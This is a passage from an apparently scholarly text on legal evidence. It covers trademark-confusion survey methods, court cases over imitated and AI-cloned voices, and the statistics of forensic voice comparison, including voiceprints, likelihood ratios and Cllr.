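The calculation assumes a random sample, but most trademark surveys now use online panels of people who signed up to answer questions for rewards. Statisticians disagree about how far the usual formulas apply to such samples. The survey chapter describes panels as generally adequate for comparing randomly assigned groups and less suited to estimating an exact share of the population. A net figure from a panel is therefore more trustworthy than a gross one, unless panel members react to the disputed feature differently from ordinary buyers. The margin of error reflects only chance in who was sampled. It leaves out the effect of choosing between Sunrise and Quench, which moves the result by 7 points, almost as much as the whole margin.

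### Coding and reporting the answers

Open questions produce hundreds of short texts that someone has to sort into "confused" and "not confused". In most academic research, several coders who do not know the purpose of the study sort the answers separately, and the researchers report how often the coders agree. Experts in litigation often skip the separate coding and the agreement check, on the grounds that the other side can read the answers. In a 1982 case about Tropicana orange juice, an expert reported that 43 percent of respondents thought an advertisement showed the juice as fresh-squeezed. The judge read the answers and found no more than 15 percent. In a 2015 case, the judge doubted that an expert had read the answers, since responses such as "cool" and "LOL" were still in the data.

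A proper report therefore includes every question, every answer in the respondent's own words, the screening rules, the number of people excluded and why, and the product images. The expert should also report pilot tests, which usually involve 25 to 75 people. Disclosure of pilot tests is harder to enforce, because a company can have one consultant try out several versions of a survey and hire a second to run the most favourable one and testify. Some commentators say that lawyers must disclose these tests. If nobody does, the court sees only the selected result, as it would if it heard only the most striking of 352 generated songs.

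### How much confusion is enough

No statute sets how much confusion a survey must find to support a trademark claim. In *Union Carbide*, the Seventh Circuit listed earlier cases in which judges had treated 11.4, 18, 24 and 25 percent as support for a finding of likely confusion. The Eighth Circuit described about 25 percent as sufficient and cited a case over the name Beefeater in which the figure was 15 percent. In a 2018 Fifth Circuit case, Viacom reported 30 percent confusion in its survey about a planned restaurant named The Krusty Krab, after the one in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and won. In 1983, the Seventh Circuit ruled that 7.6 percent weighed against infringement in a dispute between the salad dressings Yogowhip and Miracle Whip.

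These numbers are hard to compare because the older ones are mostly gross figures from surveys without a control. A gross figure of 11.4 percent would leave no net confusion if 12 percent of respondents gave the same answer about a control. A judge who uses the old cases to assess a modern net figure of 12 points is therefore comparing a net figure with mostly gross ones.

Judges also weigh the survey with other evidence, such as how closely the products compete and how much care buyers take. The Seventh Circuit thought surveys more useful for cheap goods, since buyers study expensive ones more carefully. Courts seldom consider the sampling margin. In the worked example, the interval of 11 to 27 points includes levels of confusion that some courts would find weak and levels that most would find strong.

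### How much surveys affect the result

*Union Carbide* is the clearest example of surveys deciding a case, because the appeals court said that without them it might have let the trial ruling stand. Some courts also count the lack of a survey against a brand owner who could have afforded one, reasoning that the owner probably expected a bad result.

Other evidence suggests that surveys play a smaller role. Zhang and colleagues cite empirical studies of trademark rulings in which judges' views on how alike the marks look carried by far the most weight, and report that judges sometimes set outside evidence aside in favor of their own impressions. A judge who already thinks two logos are alike can find a flaw in almost any survey with contrary results. The two Eveready rulings show how much discretion judges have, since one court gave the survey answers almost no weight and the other treated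 the same answers as close to decisive.

In 1980 the Eighth Circuit said that technical defects in a survey affect its weight, not its admissibility. Courts still often respond this way, but it fits poorly with the judge's duty to screen expert evidence under the current Rule 702. A survey with a hopeless control should fail that screening, and a jury is poorly placed to correct for the flaw.

### Unsure respondents

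Standard formats also count a guess the same as a firm belief, so a shopper who says "Squirt, I suppose" adds as much to the total as one who is certain. Barton Beebe, Roy Germano, Christopher Sprigman and Joel Steckel have shown in experiments that these formats hide how unsure people are, and they discuss the problem in their 2023 commentary, *Incorporating Uncertainty in Trademark Surveys*.

The expert in the worked example could also have asked people how sure they were. If 20 of the 62 confused people in the test group and 4 of the 24 in the control group were sure, net confusion counting only those people would be 10 percent minus 2 percent, or 8 points instead of 19. Both figures are accurate, but the lower one leaves out unsure shoppers, who may read the label if the purchase is important enough. They might not bother for a cheap drink, so the higher figure could be the better guide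 to what buyers do. The Phoenix survey let women say that they did not know, and 43 percent did, but it did not record how sure the others were.

Reporting both figures would require one extra question and would help distinguish a survey in which a few people are badly misled from one in which many are vaguely unsure.

### Detecting a slanted survey with brain scans

Many scholars think standard trademark surveys are easy to slant toward one side, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship. Zhang and colleagues tested whether brain imaging could reveal the slant. They compared two real brands, Reese's Peanut Butter Cups and the cleaning product OxiClean, each with a set of competitors. Two invented products, Pieces and OxyClear, served as the accused imitators.

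The researchers wrote three versions of a similarity survey and gave them to separate groups recruited online. One was meant to be neutral, one favoured the brand owners and referred to "copycats", and one favoured the imitators and referred to "trademark bullies". The slanted versions also differed in subtler ways, such as how people recorded their answers and which criteria they were told to use. In the version that favoured the brand owners, Pieces and OxyClear appeared far more similar to the real brands than any competitor did. In the version that favoured the imitators, they scored about the same as the competitors.

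The slant shifted the scores of the accused products much more than those of the comparison products, so subtracting one from the other would not have removed it. A control corrects for bias that affects both groups equally, but a biased expert can shift one group's scores more than the other's.

For the brain measure, 26 people lay in a scanner and watched a stream of product pictures without knowing the study's purpose. When someone sees two similar pictures in quick succession, the brain regions that recognise objects respond less strongly to the second. The researchers used the size of this drop to score how similar each competitor looked to the real brand, on a scale where 1 was the response to seeing the same product twice. They never asked these people to judge similarity, so no question could influence them.

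The scores' correlation with the neutral survey was 0.86 for sweets and 0.71 for cleaning products, compared with 0.09 to 0.40 for the slanted surveys. The neutral survey was still the closest match after the researchers removed the most obvious slant, such as the references to copycats and bullies.

The finding is promising but limited. The correlations rest on about ten products in each category, and slightly fewer for the slanted surveys. The neutral survey asked for ratings from 1 to 7, while the slanted ones recorded the share of people who called two products similar, and a graded scale may fit a graded brain signal better regardless of how the questions are worded. The scanner also measures how alike two packages look, whereas the legal test is whether buyers will mistake their source. Finally, an expert slanting a survey for a real case would probably do it more subtly than these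 surveys did.

Still, the researchers explain persuasively why courts might need such a check. There is no agreed standard for a neutral survey, so a judge has little to go on when two experts accuse each other of bias. *A New Addition to the Trademark Litigator's Tool Kit* (Bartholomew, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the brain measure to practising lawyers. The 2023 study also makes a cheaper approach possible, in which a neutral expert reruns a disputed survey with the wording changed. If the net figure falls from 25 points to 8, the court will know that the wording produced much of the original figure, but will still have to decide which wording was fairer.

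### Online panels and simulated shoppers

Most surveys in trademark and false-advertising cases now take place online, which removes interviewer errors but makes it harder to know who is answering. The survey chapter recommends puzzles that are hard to automate, checks for several submissions from one device, and a question asking people to explain an answer, so that the expert can exclude those who type nonsense. The explanation question catches bored people and crude bots, but not someone who uses a language model to fill in the form, because the model's explanation will be fluent and relevant. Panel companies therefore need to verify that a particular person exists and is answering, and experts should report how the companies did this.

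An expert could also deliberately tell a language model to answer as 400 different shoppers. This would be fast and cheap enough to try twenty controls instead of one. But the model's training data may include coverage of the dispute, or trade reports showing who owns both brands, which is information ordinary shoppers lack. The simulated shoppers may also answer too much alike, in which case a thousand of them would produce a very narrow confidence interval around a wrong answer.

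A fair test would run the same survey on people and on the model, using products launched after the model's training ended, and compare the test and control groups separately, because the net figures can match even when the model is wrong about both groups. For example, if the disputed product confuses 31 percent of people and 60 percent of simulated shoppers, and the control confuses 12 percent and 41 percent, net confusion is 19 points in both surveys, but the simulated rates are 29 points too high in each group. Until simulated shoppers pass such tests across many products, an expert would do better to use them to find confusing questions and weak controls before interviewing real buyers.

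## Bette Midler, Tom Waits and the law of imitated voices

An advertiser who cannot hire a famous singer can license the song and hire a soundalike. US copyright law permits this because imitating a recording does not infringe it, but the Ninth Circuit held in 1988 and 1992 that California law can forbid it if the imitated voice is well known. The evidence in both cases was cruder than a trademark survey, consisting mostly of witnesses who said the imitation had fooled them, the recordings themselves, and what the advertising agencies had said and done while casting.

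### Ula Hedwig and the Ford commercial

In 1985 the agency Young & Rubicam made nineteen television commercials for Ford's Lincoln Mercury cars, using 1970s hits to remind young professionals of college. It tried to hire the original singers and used "sound alikes" in the ten cases where it failed. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, Judge Noonan (1988) quoted the agency's call to Bette Midler's manager, who asked whether the job was a commercial and, when told it was, answered "We are not interested."

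The agency then approached Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. Hedwig recorded an unaccompanied demo of "Do You Want to Dance" and got the job. The agency played her Midler's 1973 recording and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record", leaving out a few "aahs".

After the commercial aired, a number of people told Midler that it sounded exactly like her record. Many of Hedwig's friends told her they had thought the singer was Midler. Ken Fritz, a manager in the entertainment business with no connection to Midler, swore that he had heard the commercial more than once and thought Midler was singing. The friends' reports are probably the best evidence, since they knew Hedwig and still heard Midler. But listeners who were not fooled had no reason to contact anybody, so nobody knows what share of the audience was fooled. The song also influenced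 listeners, because anyone who knew Midler's version would expect her voice when that arrangement began.

The trial judge compared the agency's conduct to that of "the average thief" but found no law against it. Noonan agreed that California's publicity statute did not help Midler, because it covers the use of a person's "voice" and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. He held that she had a claim under judge-made law instead, relying on a case about a racing driver whose car appeared in a cigarette commercial. Viewers could not make out the driver's face, but some recognised the car.

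Noonan reasoned that Midler's voice must have had value because the agency had asked for her first and then told a substitute to copy her. Under his narrow rule, a singer has a claim when an advertiser deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product. Midler later won $400,000 from the agency, and the Los Angeles Times' *People Watch* column reported that the Ninth Circuit had upheld the award.

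### Tom Waits and the Doritos commercial

Frito-Lay's agency, Tracy-Locke, modelled a 1988 radio commercial for SalsaRio Doritos on "Step Right Up", a 1976 Tom Waits song that parodies sales patter. Waits has a gravelly voice and had often said publicly that artists should not do commercials. Judge Boochever (1992) described the casting in detail in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc*.

Executives at both companies disliked the first singer, a respected professional with a deep, bluesy voice. The agency then auditioned Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had performed Waits songs for more than ten years and had consciously perfected his imitation. The creative team "did a double take". The musical director told Carter he probably wouldn't get the job because sounding so much like Waits could cause legal trouble, but the agency hired him anyway. At the recording session, the executive producer, David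 Brenner, asked him to "back off" the imitation, and nobody liked the result. Brenner recorded an alternate version with another singer as a precaution.

On the day of the commercial's release, Robert Grossman, an agency vice president, spoke to a lawyer by phone for ten minutes. Grossman said the commercial captured the feeling of Waits's music but did not mention that the singer sounded like Waits. The lawyer warned that Waits might sue but thought the suit would fail, because the law does not protect a singer's style. Grossman offered Frito-Lay both versions, recommended Carter's, and promised that the agency would cover any liability. Frito-Lay chose Carter's, and more than 250 stations played it. Waits heard it while appearing on a Los Angeles radio programme.

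At the trial in 1990, the jurors heard many Waits recordings and the commercial, and numerous witnesses testified that they had thought Waits was singing. The jury awarded him $375,000 in compensation: $100,000 for the fee his services would have earned, $200,000 for distress, and $75,000 for damage to his reputation and future fees. It also awarded $2 million in punitive damages, three-quarters of it against the agency. The Ninth Circuit upheld these awards and struck out only a further $100,000 for false endorsement, because it compensated Waits for the same fee twice.

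The casting evidence mattered most for the punitive award, because it showed that the agency's staff knew about the three-month-old *Midler* ruling and went ahead. It was also good evidence of likeness, because people who listen to singers for a living had said, before anyone sued and against their own employer's interest, that Carter sounded too much like Waits. But Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan's experiment suggests that knowing the copying was deliberate may have made the jurors hear more likeness.

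The agency had also made an alternate version that was nearly a ready-made control, though Boochever mentions no one using it that way. Playing each version to a separate group of Waits listeners would have shown how much of the confusion came from the script and music and how much from Carter's imitation.

### Where a voice ends and a style begins

Frito-Lay and the agency admitted copying Waits's style but denied copying his voice. They wanted the judge to tell jurors that style includes mood, phrasing, timing, loudness, and whether a performer sings or talks, and that anyone may use it. The judge refused because the instructions on this claim were already limited to voice. The appeals court agreed, and noted that Waits's own lawyer had told the jury that anyone may copy a style.

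The jurors also had to decide the false endorsement claim, which falls under federal trademark law. For that claim, the judge allowed them to consider Waits's singing style, songwriting style and manner of presentation. This made their task harder, because they had to weigh his style for this claim but disregard it for the other, after hearing the same recordings.

Defence experts testified that whether people recognise a voice depends on what they expect to hear, and that a similar style makes a voice easier to recognise. Boochever held that their distinction between a distinctive voice and a recognisable one had "no basis in law". The distinction is still plausible as a claim about hearing. Lund's listeners had trouble separating a tune from its arrangement, and there is little reason to expect people to separate a singer's voice from the phrasing any better.

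It isn't clear whether Waits's rasp is part of his voice, which the law protects, or part of his style, which it doesn't. Carter had learned to produce the rasp, which suggests that it is a technique, and anyone may use a technique. But if the rasp is only style, the law would protect little of what makes Waits recognisable.

One of the trial judge's jury instructions largely avoids the problem. It required the imitation to be so good that people familiar with Waits's voice believed he was performing, and it was not enough for the singer to remind them of him. This replaces a question about categories with one about mistaken identity, which a listening test can answer. However, Boochever noted in a footnote that the instruction had added a requirement of actual confusion to the *Midler* test. The court declined to say whether that was correct, so the case did not settle whether a singer must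 prove that anyone was fooled.

Other musicians soon tried to extend the rule to guitar playing. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Carlos Santana had sued Miller Beer over a sound-alike guitar version of "Black Magic Woman" and settled, and that Chris Isaak's lawyers were objecting to an Infiniti car commercial with a guitar part like the one in "Wicked Game". A guitarist's sound comes from equipment and technique, so these claims seem to have protected only style.

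### Voice actors and their AI clones

Hiring a human imitator creates witnesses, because someone has to find, audition and instruct the performer, whereas a software user may only have to pick a voice from a menu. Since 2024, courts in Beijing, New York and Berlin have sided with voice actors in disputes over AI voices, though the New York ruling was only preliminary. None of the actors had to be as famous as Midler, and the courts relied on different listeners.

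In New York, the actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated narration. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Judge Oetken (2025) summarized their account, which he had to assume was true at that stage. Anonymous buyers on the freelance site Fiverr paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 for recordings. The buyers told Lehrman the recordings were for research only, and told Sage they were test scripts for internal use. Lovo then sold clones of the two voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The actors found out when they heard the Kyle Snow voice narrating part of a podcast.

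Oetken ruled that the plaintiffs had "easily cleared the bar" for alleging that people could recognise their voices. They had attached declarations from industry professionals, and Lovo had advertised its clones as "practically indistinguishable" from the real thing. Lovo had also admitted in a letter that it made both characters from the Fiverr recordings, so neither side disputed where the voices came from. The advertising is weaker proof than the letter, because companies exaggerate and a general claim about a product doesn't show that a particular clone is good.

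New York's law protects the voice of "any living person", so the actors did not have to be widely known. Oetken also addressed a version of the voice and style problem. He acknowledged that a voice is a bundle of traits such as tone and pitch, but the legislature had chosen to protect the whole voice, and the actors alleged that Lovo had copied all of it. He dismissed the copyright claims over the clones' output because the clones speak new words and copyright does not protect a voice.

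The Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor surnamed Yin in April 2024. A media company had passed Yin's recordings to a software firm, which turned them into a product that could read any text aloud in Yin's voice. According to a case summary from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, the court held that an AI voice is identifiable if the general public, or the public in relevant fields, can connect it with a particular person by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. That definition includes features that the *Waits* defendants would have called style.

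Yin's evidence was unusually strong. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China's Beijing Internet Court Recognizes Personality Rights in Generative AI Case* reported that a friend had noticed the voice in other people's videos, and Yin traced it to its source. The law firm Marks & Clerk notes that the defendant admitted using only Yin's recordings to train the voice. The court ordered the media company and the software firm to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, in damages, but ordered none from a third company that had bought the product in good faith. Neither side appealed, so the ruling is final, according to CIPLawyer's *China's first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024).

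In December 2024 a court in Chengdu decided a similar case the other way. A voice actor claimed that "Meng Shuai", a voice in an app, copied his. The company said it had trained the voice on open-source or licensed recordings, and the court did not make it disclose them. The actor submitted four reports that scored the similarity between 88 and 95 percent, while the company submitted two that scored it at about 63 and 65 percent. The judges set the scores aside and listened to the voices in court. They heard similarities, but thought the general public would not connect the app's voice with the actor.

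Marks & Clerk reports criticism that the court demanded celebrity-level recognition, which would leave most voice actors unprotected. The criticism is fair, since the people who hire an unknown actor know the voice, and the actor could lose their business to a clone. The judges had a better reason to distrust the scores, because the two sides measured the same voices and got very different numbers. But the judges then relied on their own hearing instead, whose error rate nobody had measured either. In June 2025 China's Supreme People's Court chose the Beijing ruling as one of its model cases, which suggests it favours the broader test.

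The Berlin case concerned Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis into German. A YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers used an AI voice in two videos mocking the government, and linked at the end of each to a shop selling "woke zero" T-shirts. The YouTuber said the software had suggested the voice, which sounded "heroic". In August 2025 the regional court, LG Berlin II (2025), ordered the YouTuber to pay €4,000 plus legal costs.

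The judges asked whether a not insignificant part of the audience would think that Lehmann had spoken the commentary. They relied on comments under the videos, some of which named him, and on their own familiarity with his dubbing voice. *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning* (2025), on the intellectual property blog IPKat, calls this an almost trademark-like test. But a trademark survey asks everyone in its sample, while comments come only from viewers who choose to post, and one comment naming Lehmann can prompt the next. The judges did not count the comments or estimate how many viewers had noticed no resemblance.

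The YouTuber's side objected that the voice in the videos differed from the one Lehmann used in court. The judges answered that he spoke there in his normal voice, not the one he uses for Willis. The voice they protected was thus partly a performance, which is difficult to distinguish from a style.

They also called the likeness deliberate without explaining how they knew, although the YouTuber blamed the software's suggestion. In *Waits*, the auditions showed that the likeness was deliberate. With an AI voice, evidence of intent may be in the prompts, the menu's description of the voice, or the developer's choice of training recordings.

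To set the amount, the court heard from an agent who had found work for Lehmann for years. The agent put the minimum fee for a video advertisement at about €1,800. The court settled on €2,000 per video because the channel was large and the use had no time limit. The ruling was not yet final when heise's *Personal rights* reported it.

### How statutes define a voice

Noonan read "voice" in California's statute as the person's own voice, so the statute did not cover Hedwig's imitation. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects any sound that people can readily identify and attribute to a particular individual, whether it contains the real voice or a simulation. It also applies to companies that distribute tools whose main purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission.

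The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right across the United States. Anyone who makes or distributes an unauthorised digital replica of a person's voice or appearance could be liable (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). The version introduced in the Senate in 2025 defined a replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as the individual. Hedwig's and Carter's imitations would fit Tennessee's definition but not this one, because no computer generated them.

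Both texts depend on the words "readily identifiable", and neither specifies who must be able to identify the voice. The Beijing and Chengdu courts disagreed on this. If the listeners are the general public, an unknown actor will nearly always lose because few of them know the voice, just as an Eveready survey understates confusion about a small brand. If they are the actor's clients, a court could play them the disputed voice among several foils and count how many pick the actor. People can also identify the target of a bad impression, so legislators could require that listeners mistake the voice for the real one, as the *Waits* trial judge did.

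The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the federal bill on 18 June 2026 (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). The committee approved a substitute text (LegiScan, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026), so the definition may have changed. On 21 November, lawmakers were still debating the bill and its effect on free speech (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

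## Voiceprints and the statistics of comparing voices

The judges in Chengdu set aside the similarity scores that both sides had submitted. Such a score means little to a judge who doesn't know how often recordings of two different people score just as high. Forensic scientists took about forty years to account for that frequency in their work. By then an older method, the voiceprint, had helped convict people even though nobody knew its error rate in real cases.

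### Matching pictures of sound

A spectrogram is a picture of a sound. Time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top, and darker marks mean more energy. In the 1940s, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed a machine that drew spectrograms. It played a short recording repeatedly while a stylus marked one thin line for each frequency band on a rotating drum of paper.

In 1962 Lawrence Kersta of Bell argued that a trained person could recognise a speaker from spectrograms. He recorded people saying the same word several times, put each spectrogram on a card, and asked trained subjects to sort the shuffled cards by speaker. *Voiceprints, like fingerprints, may be unique and almost unchangeable* (1962), a summary of the tests, reported that the subjects were right in more than 97 percent of about 25,000 decisions. Kersta later sold the spectrogram machine under the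 name Voiceprint, trained police officers and testified in court.

Sorting voiceprint cards by speaker is easier than identifying a voice in a police investigation. In the sorting task, every card belongs to one of a few speakers, and each speaker has several cards. An examiner comparing a threatening phone call with one suspect's voice has no guarantee that the suspect made the call.

Other researchers could not reproduce Kersta's results, according to *Voice Identification Research*, a report on a study that the Michigan State Police commissioned to settle the matter. In 1968 Kenneth Stevens and colleagues gave observers spectrograms of eight reference speakers and 32 test items, some of them from speakers outside that group. The observers often mistook an outsider for one of the eight. People who listened to the same speech made fewer of these mistakes. The observers had very little training,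 though, and might have done better with more.

The Michigan State University study was much larger. Between 1968 and 1970 Oscar Tosi's team recorded 250 speakers, drawn at random from about 25,000 male students, and trained 29 examiners for about a month. The examiners worked alone or in groups of two or three, looked only at spectrograms and had to reach a decision every time. They completed 34,992 trials. In the first half, with nine words to compare, they were wrong in 8.9 percent of trials, making a false identification in 4.3 percent and missing a match in 4.6 percent.

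Courts later quoted two other figures from Tosi, a false identification rate of 6.3 percent and a rate of 2.4 percent that excludes comparisons the examiners had doubts about. The lower rate applies only if examiners in real cases also decline to give a conclusion when in doubt. The speakers were students repeating set words, with no reason to disguise their voices.

### Courts on both sides

In *People v. King* (1968), the California Court of Appeal overturned Edward Lee King's conviction because other scientists had not verified Kersta's claims. According to the court, Kersta's opinion was the only evidence that a voice on a tape from a CBS documentary was King's.

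Eight years later, in *People v. Kelly* (1976), the Supreme Court of California unanimously overturned an extortion conviction. Ernest Nash, a Michigan police lieutenant whom Kersta had trained, was the only witness on whether scientists accepted the method. He testified that people who knew and used voiceprints considered them reliable. That is a poor test, since anyone who had tried the method and lost faith in it would have stopped using it. Nash had also testified in many of the cases from other courts that the judges reviewed, so those rulings rested on fewer independent opinions than it would seem from their number.

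Federal courts disagreed too. In 1974 the appeals court in Washington ruled that scientists had not accepted the method widely enough. The next year two other appeals courts allowed it, according to the Southern District of New York's decision in *United States v. Williams* (1977). The Second Circuit's 1978 decision in the appeal of that case, also called *United States v. Williams*, is the most detailed defence of voiceprints by an appeals court.

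The expert, Frank Lundgren, found 13 matches between the dealer's recorded calls and a sample of Isiah Williams's voice, and the examiners' association required ten. Williams listed 17 scientists who opposed using the method in court and 10 who favoured it, but the judges refused to decide by "counting (scientific) noses". They relied instead on Tosi's error rates and on an argument that the method was safe for defendants, because a poor recording would make one person's voice look like two people's, not make two voices look alike.

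The safety argument is doubtful because recording conditions can also hide real differences between speakers, as Morrison and Enzinger (2019) point out in *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*. An old telephone line, for example, carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, so some of the differences between two voices are never recorded.

Like Arrand Parsons's count of 24 shared notes, the ten-match rule lacked a baseline, because nobody knew how many matches two strangers' voices would typically produce. Lundgren had been cautious, declaring a positive identification in only 8 percent of about 200 cases and reaching no conclusion in 76 percent. But the court cited no independent check on whether those roughly 16 identifications were right.

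By then the FBI had asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the question. A committee of eight experts from its research arm, the National Research Council, reported in February 1979, and the FBI agent Bruce Koenig summarised the findings for police officers. The committee noted that a fingerprint stays the same, but a word changes at least slightly each time someone says it. Researchers had measured error rates for only a few of the many combinations of voice, equipment and examiner found in real cases. For most forensic work to date, "objectively justified error rates are virtually impossible to determine". The committee took no position on whether courts should admit voiceprints, but said that any witness who used one should explain these limits. The FBI already used voiceprints only for leads and did not testify about them.

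The report did not stop courts from admitting voiceprints. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual *Admissibility Of Spectrograms (Voice Prints)* says that most courts that considered the question had allowed them, and suggests that *Daubert* had weakened the 1974 ruling against them. But *Daubert* gave judges a reason to ask about error rates, the method's weakest point. In 2003 a federal court in Texas found spectrographic testimony inadmissible in *United States v. Angleton*, which Morrison and Thompson (2017) review in *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony*. Police use has lasted longer, and in a 2016 INTERPOL survey, 21 of the 44 agencies that could compare voices still used spectrograms.

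### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Automatic systems compare voices using measurements instead of an examiner's visual judgment. A typical older system takes a slice of speech every hundredth of a second and describes the shape of its sound with about 14 numbers. It also records how fast those numbers are changing and how fast those rates are changing, for a total of about 42 numbers per slice. A statistical model, or in newer systems a neural network, condenses the recording into one description of the voice. The software then compares two such descriptions and produces a score.

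A high similarity score isn't enough by itself, because two voices may be alike in ways that are common. Morrison and Enzinger give the example of average pitch. Many men speak at around 120 hertz, so two recordings at that pitch are weak evidence of a single speaker. Two recordings at 70 hertz are much stronger evidence because few men speak that low. This is the base rate problem from the music cases, and speaker-recognition systems deal with it by modelling a large sample of other voices as well as the two being compared.

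A voice comparison score has no fixed meaning until someone calibrates it on known examples. Suppose an anonymous phone call and a suspect's police interview get a score of 0.72. To calibrate that score, the examiner collects 1,000 pairs of recordings in which both voices belong to the same person, and 1,000 pairs in which they belong to different people. Each pair has one phone call and one interview.

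1. Of the same-speaker pairs, 120 score between 0.70 and 0.74, which is 12 percent.
2. Of the different-speaker pairs, 4 score in that range, which is 0.4 percent.
3. Dividing 12 by 0.4 gives 30.

The result is a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 30 means that the score is 30 times more probable if the caller and the suspect are the same person than if they are different people.

The ratio of 30 depends heavily on those four different-speaker pairs. If two had landed in the range, the ratio would be 60, and if six had, it would be 20. The ratio also depends on the width of the range. With simulated pitch data, Morrison and Enzinger got ratios of 5.45, 3.57 and 3.00 from the same evidence by using bands 10, 5 and 1 hertz wide. So practitioners usually fit a smooth curve to the scores from all the pairs, not just the few nearby.

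The choice of known pairs matters even more. Studio recordings would make the system look better than it is on phone calls. If the examiner compared a man's voice with a sample of women's voices, an ordinary male voice would look rare and the ratio would be far too high.

### Why the examiner leaves out the prior

The probability that a suspect is the caller depends on both the likelihood ratio and how likely it was before anyone compared the voices. Suppose the caller must be one of 100 people, including the suspect, all equally likely. The odds that it is the suspect start at 1 to 99. A likelihood ratio of 30 raises them to 30 to 99, which is a probability of 30 out of 129, or about 23 percent. The evidence has greatly raised the probability, from 1 percent to 23 percent, but it is still more likely that someone else made the call.

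| Who could have made the call | Prior odds | Odds after the voice evidence | Chance it was the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, equally likely | 1 to 999 | 30 to 999 | 3% |
| 100 people | 1 to 99 | 30 to 99 | 23% |
| 10 people | 1 to 9 | 30 to 9 | 77% |
| The suspect or one other person | 1 to 1 | 30 to 1 | 97% |

Choosing a row in this table is the court's job. The choice depends on alibis, phone records and witnesses, and the examiner has no special knowledge of these. If the examiner took them into account, the jury would count the alibi twice, once on its own and again as part of the expert's opinion. Knowing about the other evidence might also bias the comparison.

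An examiner who says "I am 97 percent sure it's him" has therefore chosen the bottom row, perhaps without noticing. The older scales, with steps such as "probable identification", have the same problem. A flat "identification" is worse because it amounts to infinite odds, which no alibi could outweigh. Half of the 44 agencies in the INTERPOL survey reported using this approach, in which an examiner declares an identification, an exclusion or no conclusion.

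Jurors don't usually put a number on their beliefs, so few will do this multiplication, and some will mistake "30 times" for the odds of guilt. Putting the likelihood ratio into words doesn't solve this, since people understand phrases such as "much more probable" differently. An expert could instead give the jury a table like the one above, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the rest of the case.

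### Testing under the conditions of the case

An error rate is a poor measure for a system that reports likelihood ratios, because it counts all errors equally. If two recordings come from different people, ratios of 1.1 and 1,000 are both wrong, but the first would barely mislead a jury and the second could lead it to convict someone. Researchers therefore use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which penalises a system more heavily the more strongly its ratios favour the wrong conclusion.

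For a same-speaker pair the penalty is log₂(1 + 1/LR), where LR is the likelihood ratio. For a different-speaker pair it is log₂(1 + LR). Cllr is the average penalty on the same-speaker pairs plus the average on the different-speaker pairs, divided by two. Here is a toy test with four pairs:

| True answer | Likelihood ratio reported | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 30 | 0.05 |
| Same speaker | 2 | 0.58 |
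| Different speakers | 1/20 | 0.07 |
| Different speakers | 3 | 2.00 |

The averages are 0.32 and 1.04, so Cllr is 0.68. Most of that comes from the last pair, where the system's ratio favored the wrong conclusion. A ratio of 1,000 there would have raised that pair's penalty from 2.00 to 9.97. A perfect system would have a Cllr of 0, and one that always gave a ratio of 1, which is uninformative but not misleading, would have a Cllr of 1.

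*Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) calls Cllr the established standard for evidence of this kind and uses it to test whether two texts have the same author. Recent voice systems can score very well on this measure. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) cites a neural-network system whose Cllr fell from 0.189 to 0.163 with a better statistical model. That test used male voices in matched recording conditions, which real cases often lack.

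A system can have a high Cllr because it is poor at telling voices apart or because its likelihood ratios misstate the strength of the evidence. *Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023) separates the two causes by subtracting the lowest Cllr achievable with the same scores from the actual Cllr. The difference is the calibration loss, which better calibration data can often reduce.

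Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, set out when such a system is good enough for court. Their main recommendations are:

- Test the system on pairs that reflect the case, with one recording like the unknown speaker's and one like the suspect's, and with speakers who played no part in its training.
- Tell the court which population the comparison assumes, and that the choice of test data was a judgement call.
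- Report Cllr together with a Tippett plot, a graph of every ratio the test produced, so that a reader can see how often the system pointed the wrong way and how far.
- Be suspicious of a result far outside that range. If no ratio in the test exceeded 100, a ratio of 10,000 in the case probably reflects a mistake.
- Stop if suitable data don't exist or the system is badly calibrated.

A system passes if its Cllr is below 1, which seems very lenient. The group reasons that a weak but well-calibrated system produces weak likelihood ratios, which a court can use honestly. For example, three independent ratios of 3 that address the same question multiply to 27. This argument is sound as long as the calibration holds, so with such a low pass mark, validation depends mostly on the choice of test data, which is still one person's judgement.

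The group also described its statement as what the relevant scientific community generally accepts, which is close to the wording of the *Frye* test. Most of the thirteen contributors work on forensic evidence, and several build or use these systems. In 1978 the Second Circuit observed that voiceprints were also popular with the scientists who worked with them and unpopular with the rest. But Nash could offer little support for voiceprints beyond his colleagues' opinion, while outsiders can rerun a validation test of these systems.

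In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published the analysis, interpretation and reporting parts of ISO 21043, an international standard for forensic work in general. The interpretation part also weighs findings under competing explanations. Because the standard covers every forensic field, it doesn't set a performance requirement for voice systems, and examiners still need something like the 2021 consensus for that.

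### Listeners against software

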